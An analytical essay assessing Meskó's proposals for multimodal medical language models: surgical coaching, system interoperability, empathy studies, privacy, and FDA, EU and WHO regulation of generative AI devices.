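In the fourth dialogue, a trainee heart surgeon practises a coronary bypass in virtual reality. The model watches and tells the trainee to turn the hand 15 degrees to the left. It later identifies an unexpected branch of an artery as a common variation, highlights it in the simulation and advises more tension on the stitches. The model has more authority here than in the other scenes because the trainee follows its instructions. No patient is at risk, although the trainee could learn a bad habit.

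The scene may need less video understanding than Meskó suggests. A simulator has to track the hand and the scalpel to draw them, so ordinary software could measure the 15 degrees. The model would then mainly explain the correction and answer questions.

Meskó cites no test of surgical guidance. In its video calls, AMIE did a simpler version of the task, guiding patients through movements and noticing mistakes. It did this better than the doctors, but it once failed to notice that a patient was moving the left knee instead of the right. It also has to wait its turn to speak, so it can't interrupt a patient who is doing an exercise wrong. Taking turns would be enough for Meskó's trainee, who stops to ask before each step, but a trainee who doesn't know that anything is wrong would need a coach that can interrupt.

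### The hub between hospital systems

Meskó also wants the M-LLM to connect programs by translating information from patient records, radiology AI and decision support tools into common formats and passing it between them. With the model as a hub, eight programs would need only eight links, rather than the 28 needed to connect every pair directly.

In the popular article, Meskó adds that no single company will ever build such a link because none has access to the others' AI data. He argues that an M-LLM could communicate with each system individually. But an M-LLM also comes from a single company, and it needs the same permission as any other program to use a competitor's software. It also needs only a radiology AI's findings, not the data behind that AI. If the vendor provides no way to retrieve those findings, the M-LLM can't use them, even if it understands every format.

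In 2026, shared standards do much of the translating that Meskó assigned to the model. One of them, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), is the subject of a 2018 article he cites. FHIR divides a record into standard units, such as a prescription or a laboratory result, which one program can request from another. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, does a similar job for AI models. A software provider publishes a list describing the operations it allows. The model chooses an operation and fills in the details, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model.

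If a cardiologist asked whether a patient's last chest scan showed anything unusual, the model would request the report through such a connection and explain it in plain language, much as Meskó imagined. It wouldn't have to work out the record system's format, because people would already have agreed on one. A model is still useful for text that follows no standard, such as a dictated report that has to become a coded entry. If it confused left and right while coding the report, the wrong entry would look as reliable as a correct one.

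The most visible hubs so far are for patients. In *Top Digital Health And Healthcare AI Trends To Watch In 2026*, Meskó reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which encourages users to upload their medical histories and records, and that Anthropic did the same with Claude a few days later. In January he called the two companies the winners of the race in health care so far.

These products partly avoid the access problem, because patients can hand over their own records whether or not the software companies cooperate. But a patient can't give the model access to a hospital's radiology AI, so the cardiologist in Meskó's example, who wants to use a tool that only radiologists can open, still depends on the hospital and the vendor.

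### Augmenting or replacing doctors

Meskó calls the human touch "irreplaceable" in the article but gives no evidence for this. He gives some reasons in *10 Things You Can Definitely Expect From The Future Of Healthcare AI*, where he argues that AI lacks empathy, while doctors draw on intuition, experience and an understanding of each patient, and that complex tools will always need skilled people to interpret their output. The page is dated April 2026, but these views may be older because his website puts new dates on old articles. For example, one dated June 2025 presents GPT-4o, from May 2024, as the latest announcement.

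The claim about empathy is true if it means that a model doesn't care about the patient, but recent studies give less support to the idea that patients and observers will notice the difference. In the video study by Nagda and colleagues, the doctors who assessed the calls gave AMIE 82% for empathy and the human doctors 71%, while the actors saw no significant difference. The study's abstract reports that the actors leaned towards the human doctors for rapport and partnership, but omits that this preference wasn't statistically significant.

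Language models also do well on tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies.

These results probably understate what doctors offer. Nagda and colleagues had the human doctors turn their cameras off because AMIE has no face, which removed eye contact and facial expressions. The patients were also actors, with no real illness to fear. Patients may also behave differently with a machine. Nagda and colleagues cite a study by Reis and colleagues in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were writing to a chatbot rather than a doctor. Physical examination is even harder to replace, since it requires touch and can't be done over a video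 call.

Meskó's point about skilled interpreters is weaker than it was in 2023. AMIE matched or beat the doctors without a doctor interpreting its output, although Nagda and colleagues say it isn't ready for real use. They also cite a randomised, blinded evaluation in which AI assistance reduced clinically significant errors among cardiologists handling complex cases. That supports doctors and AI working together, but it doesn't show that the cardiologists will always be necessary.

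Doctors may also find some of a model's errors hard to catch. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which measures the harm that AI advice could do to patients, found that most of the harm came from omissions. A doctor can spot a wrong drug in a treatment plan more easily than a missing test.

Meskó's only source for the claim that M-LLMs could fill the staffing gap is an essay he co-wrote four years before ChatGPT was released. In that essay, *Will artificial intelligence solve the human resource crisis in healthcare?* (2018), Meskó, Hetényi and Győrffy argue more cautiously that AI could "ease" the crisis once technical, ethical and legal obstacles are removed.

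Other researchers shared his optimism. For *Potential of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2024), Denecke, May and Rivera Romero surveyed a panel in three rounds between April and June 2023. The panel agreed that LLMs would automate more processes and speed up diagnosis and treatment. Only two of the 21 people who finished the survey called themselves experts in LLMs, and none of them was measuring staff time.

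Using AI for paperwork is probably the safest way to save doctors time. Meskó calls 2025 "the year of AI scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, and expects them to break through in 2026. He doesn't say how many hours they save. Scribes fit his view that AI should augment doctors, because the doctor still sees every patient.

A system like AMIE could save doctors far more time, but only by taking over consultations, which is closer to replacing them. Its video calls lasted about nine minutes, as long as the doctors' own. A doctor could cover three times as many patients if checking each call took three minutes, but there would be no gain if it took nine. Even tripling the number of patients each doctor covers would do little for the shortage of nurses and carers, who spend much of their day washing, lifting and treating patients by hand.

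## Risks, clinical validation and oversight

Meskó names the main obstacles to multimodal LLMs near the end of his article. He rarely says how these obstacles would harm a patient, though most of them could.

### Barriers to a safe model

An M-LLM needs large, varied and well-labelled training datasets for every kind of data it handles, and Meskó notes that such datasets were limited in 2023. For example, a model trained on thousands of labelled throat photos but only a few cough recordings may base its answer about a patient's cough almost entirely on the photo, and the patient would have no way to tell.

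Meskó still considers labelling essential. In his April 2026 list of ten expectations for healthcare AI, he predicts that medicine will celebrate its data annotators, the people who label scans and transcribe consultations. The need for labelling is less certain because RADAR, the Chinese system for abdominal CT scans, was trained on existing hospital reports. But those reports contain radiologists' mistakes, which a model can learn to repeat.

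Meskó also worries that approved tools will lose their tested reliability inside a larger model because of differences in network design and inconsistent data. If the M-LLM calls the tool as a separate program, the tool's design no longer matters, but the M-LLM can still send it a badly cropped image or turn "cannot rule out a blockage" into "no blockage". For example, if a tool detected 96% of blocked arteries and the M-LLM correctly passed on 95% of those findings, together they would find about 91%, and the share of missed patients would rise from 4% to 9%.

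Nobody can easily follow how a model reaches its answer. The article calls this "black box" problem philosophical, but it is also practical, because a doctor who disagrees with a model needs to know what its answer is based on. Asking the model for an explanation isn't enough, since general models gave flawed explanations even when their ECG diagnoses were correct.

Meskó warns that M-LLMs can absorb bias from their training data but gives no example. His 2026 list includes the finding that AI can predict race from X-rays, which suggests one way a model could become biased. If doctors examined one group of patients less thoroughly, the records will contain fewer diagnoses for that group. A model trained on those records could recognise the group from the scans and learn to diagnose its members less often, even if nobody entered their race.

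Meskó expected the cost of computing to limit access. A billion people use ChatGPT every week, so cost hasn't kept these models from the public. It could still be a problem for hospitals that want to run a large model on their own machines to keep patient data in-house.

### Privacy

Meskó describes privacy both as a barrier and, in the summary figure, as a benefit of M-LLMs. The benefit depends on two methods. Federated learning trains a shared model inside each hospital and collects only the changes to the model, so patient records stay where they are. Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so the finished model would be almost the same with or without any one patient's data.

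Meskó names these methods but does not show that they would be enough. Both protect the people whose data trains the model, but not the patient in his knee surgery example, who has to send personal data to the model to use it. Noise also tends to obscure rare cases first, and these are often the cases where doctors most need help.

In the European Science-Media Hub's 2024 interview *A scientist's opinion*, Meskó says people have to ask how much privacy they would trade for better health, and he sees no ethical problem if they make that choice themselves. This view is too simple because patients may struggle to understand what they are consenting to, as Meskó and Topol (2023) had warned in *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models (or generative AI)*. Genetic data also reveals information about relatives, who may not have consented.

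### Why a general model is hard to approve

Regulators approve a medical device for a stated use. Queen of Hearts, the specialised tool from the ECG studies, reports whether an ECG shows a blocked artery. Researchers can test it by comparing its reports with later images of the patients' arteries and counting the misses and false alarms. Because the tool answers only one question, this test covers nearly everything a doctor can do with it.

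A doctor who shows the same ECG to ChatGPT can also ask whether a new drug caused the change, whether the patient can fly tomorrow or how much blood thinner to give. A good score on detecting blocked arteries is little evidence that the other answers are accurate. Adding a wrong detail, switching languages or repeating the question can also change the reply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

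The chatbot may nevertheless face less scrutiny than the narrow tool, because the FDA's oversight depends on a product's intended use. According to the systematic review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, an LLM can fall outside the device rules if its developers didn't design it for medical purposes or to replace clinical judgment. People use such models in medicine anyway. A company that sells software for finding blocked arteries from ECGs has to show that the software finds them, but a company that sells a general assistant usually doesn't have to show this, even if users upload the same ECGs to it.

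In his list of trends for 2026, Meskó quotes Elon Musk's statement that people can upload X-rays or MRI images to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, and get a diagnosis. Meskó calls this "outright dangerous". The warning is reasonable, since general models often give wrong but confident-sounding answers about difficult scans. But in the same list he praises OpenAI and Anthropic for health products that encourage people to upload their medical records, and he doesn't explain why he judges the two uses differently. One possible reason is that a record usually contains findings a doctor has already written down, so the model doesn't have to interpret the scan itself.

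### Accuracy, transparency and trials

Meskó wants accuracy standards and prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. He also wants regulators to ensure that algorithms are transparent, and doctors to tell patients when they use an M-LLM. He sets no accuracy thresholds and doesn't say who is liable when a model's advice harms someone, or who should monitor the model after release.

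Thresholds are harder to set than Meskó's one sentence on them suggests. In the 2026 study with 36 ECGs, ChatGPT was right in 67% of cases but missed 11 of 24 blocked arteries. It would have passed a regulator's test that required 65% accuracy, but it is not reliable enough for emergencies. A useful standard would need separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, based on the consequences of each error. A false alarm that leads to a second ECG does much less harm than one that leads to an operation.

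Telling patients about AI is already a legal matter. In his 2026 trends, Meskó mentions a case in which patients sued a US medical practice for recording their conversations with doctors without written consent during a trial of AI scribes.

On trials, Meskó credits the FDA with "providing examples of this approach", but four months earlier he and Topol had written that only a few of the AI devices on the FDA's list had gone through randomised trials. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 authorised AI devices, 34 (2.5%) had links to registered prospective trials. Only three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission.

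The approval route explains much of this. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Meskó, 2026) reports that 1,553 of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 came through the 510(k) route. A company using this route must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but it does not need a new clinical trial. Meskó is therefore holding M-LLMs to a standard that very few approved AI tools have met.

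Google's AMIE studies come closer to that standard, but the study with real patients used only text. Actors took part in the live video study. The randomised evaluation of AI assistance for cardiologists counted the doctors' errors, which is useful but doesn't establish that patients became healthier.

Trials of patient outcomes also have to be large. If doctors miss a serious diagnosis in 4% of patients and an M-LLM could reduce that to 3%, a trial would need about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A general model would need a separate trial for each important use, and its developer might replace it before the first trial ended.

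### The proposals with Topol

Meskó and Topol made more specific regulatory proposals in July 2023. They argued that LLMs differ from the AI tools regulators already knew because they are far larger, have uses in many fields and adapt their answers during a conversation. They also listed as an open problem whether the developer, the health professional or the institution should be liable for harm. The later M-LLM article refers only to "legal implications".

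Meskó asked regulators to create a new category for LLMs and to explain how companies could add them to existing products. He also wanted the rules to cover sound and video from the start, because a framework for text alone would soon be out of date. Within months, ChatGPT could process images and speech.

Another proposal, to distinguish models trained on medical data from general ones, is now less convincing, because a model's training is a poor guide to how much oversight it needs. General models have since outscored medical ones on a difficult radiology test, and patients consult general chatbots about medical questions too.

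Meskó and Topol also wanted regulators to assess the companies that develop LLMs, because assessing every new version would be too slow. They took the idea from the FDA's pilot precertification programme for software makers, which the FDA had already ended in September 2022 after finding that such a system would need new legislation. Even a trustworthy company can release a bad version, so some testing of the product would still be necessary.

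Meskó and Topol opposed stopping development altogether. In March 2023, prominent technologists called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Meskó and Topol replied that only governments could enforce a pause, and they agreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng that doing so would be bad policy.

### The FDA's position

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, which includes LLMs. Meskó reports this from the agency's list of AI devices, and a government spokesperson confirmed it to MedTech Dive. The confirmation is useful because the FDA compiles its list mainly by searching approval documents for AI-related terms and doesn't consider it complete.

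On 18 August 2026, the FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no rules and is not draft guidance. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the FDA asks 26 questions in the paper and proposes to judge risk by how much the software does and how serious an error would be. Software activity ranges from giving information to recommending an action, acting under supervision and, finally, acting alone.

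Meskó's hypothetical model would fall at several points on this scale, depending on its use. It recommends nothing when translating for a patient with chest pain, but a mistake could cause severe harm. Telling a trainee in virtual reality to move a hand does direct an action, though it can't injure anyone. The model could therefore need strict testing for one use and hardly any for another.

The FDA is also considering tests loosely based on how doctors qualify. A product would first go through standard benchmarks, similar to exams, and then "clinical confirmation", which could be a prospective study or shadow deployment, in which the model processes real cases without affecting care. The agency would test the finished product rather than the underlying model alone, which would address Meskó's worry that approved tools could lose accuracy when developers combine them.

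The benchmarks are the weaker half of this plan because multimodal models have kept most of their accuracy on popular medical tests with the images removed. A model could therefore pass such a test without being able to read a scan, and clinical confirmation would have to reveal that.

Meskó's demand for defined accuracy is still unmet. Lenz points out that the paper doesn't explain how developers should set the requirements that determine pass marks, which is arguably the first question. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington & Burling adds that the agency doesn't say which functions count as medical devices or how much evidence each level of risk requires. Formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance took years to follow.

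The agency is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would bring useful tools to patients sooner, but it would also expose some patients to errors that a trial might have found. In Lenz's experience, the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, even where its guidance allows it.

Meanwhile, the FDA has given a few generative AI products "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up work towards approval but doesn't allow a company to sell the product. One is Cognita's model, which drafts chest X-ray reports for radiologists. Preliminary data suggest it makes reading X-rays 18% more efficient, according to Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*.

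A pilot called TEMPO goes further and lets selected products reach patients without prior authorisation. The FDA announced the first participant in July in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* that at least two of the first four companies use generative AI. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The companies must collect and report performance data on their products, so the pilot is an early test of relying on monitoring instead of approval.

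In his 2026 list, Meskó predicts new regulatory categories for generative AI and for adaptive AI, which keeps learning after release. The discussion paper creates neither category, and Covington's lawyers read it as a sign that the FDA will keep its usual standard of evidence and adapt familiar methods.

### Europe and the World Health Organization

In the European Union, an M-LLM sold for diagnosis falls under both the medical device rules and the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The act treats AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body as high-risk, and requires risk management, human oversight and suitable training data for them. As adopted, the act applies these requirements from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

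In a 2024 interview, Meskó recommended the FDA's cooperation with the American Medical Association as an example for the EU. He also said he no longer needed to propose frameworks, because the FDA had released regulations that let companies innovate safely. That conclusion was premature for generative AI, since the agency was still asking basic questions two years later.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published non-binding guidance on large multimodal models in January 2024, less than three months after Meskó's article. It contains more than 40 recommendations, according to Sonicki (2024) in *Large multi-modal models*. The WHO wants governments to appoint an agency to approve these models and to require audits after release, so it is clearer than Meskó about who should be in charge. It also wants developers to design models for well-defined tasks, which is hard to reconcile with his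 idea of one gateway for everything.

### Responsibility after release

Many medical products will run on another company's general model. An update to that model could make a product worse after a hospital has started using it, even if the product's maker changes nothing. The FDA has suggested that developers of such models could voluntarily give it confidential information about them.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". She expects hospitals to vet the tools and use them responsibly. Large academic centres can do much of this themselves, but a rural clinic like the one in Meskó's first dialogue probably can't.

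In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue for monitoring models by capability. For example, a hospital could check how well a model summarises across all the products that use it for summarising. This suits a general model better than monitoring each product separately, because one weakness may affect several products.

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. This is convincing for hidden faults in a model, but less so when a doctor ignores a clear warning or uses the tool for something it wasn't made for. The FDA received more than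 500 comments on its paper, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*.

### What to teach doctors

Meskó wants medical schools to teach prompt engineering, among other subjects, and he has since become more emphatic about it. In his 2026 list, he called it "the number one tech skill for medical professionals." He compares it to questioning a patient, which doctors already know how to do.

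His article with Topol includes examples of good prompts. One improves on a weak prompt that asks what might cause fatigue, weight loss and dizziness. It adds that the patient is a 45-year-old man who has lost 15 pounds and has had worsening fatigue for three months, and asks which tests to run. But the improvement comes from medical detail that any doctor would give a colleague, and including it takes no special skill with AI.

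Newer systems also depend less on the user's wording. AMIE requests any missing information, so patients can give a full history without knowing about prompt engineering. Instructions can still matter. One model detected far more frustration in patients' voices when researchers instructed it to attend to how the patients spoke, but a developer can write that instruction once for every user. If regulators test finished products with ordinary users, as the FDA proposes, products that need expert prompting should do badly.

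Prompting is still useful for doctors who work with a general chatbot, especially for unusual requests, but basic data science will probably stay useful for longer. For example, in a collection of ECGs where about a quarter came from patients having a heart attack, ECG Buddy found 97% of the heart attacks and correctly cleared 97% of the other cases. If only ten people in 1,000 were having a heart attack, a tool with the same rates would find nearly all ten but also raise about 30 false alarms. Before acting on an alarm, a doctor needs to know that only about one in four would be real.
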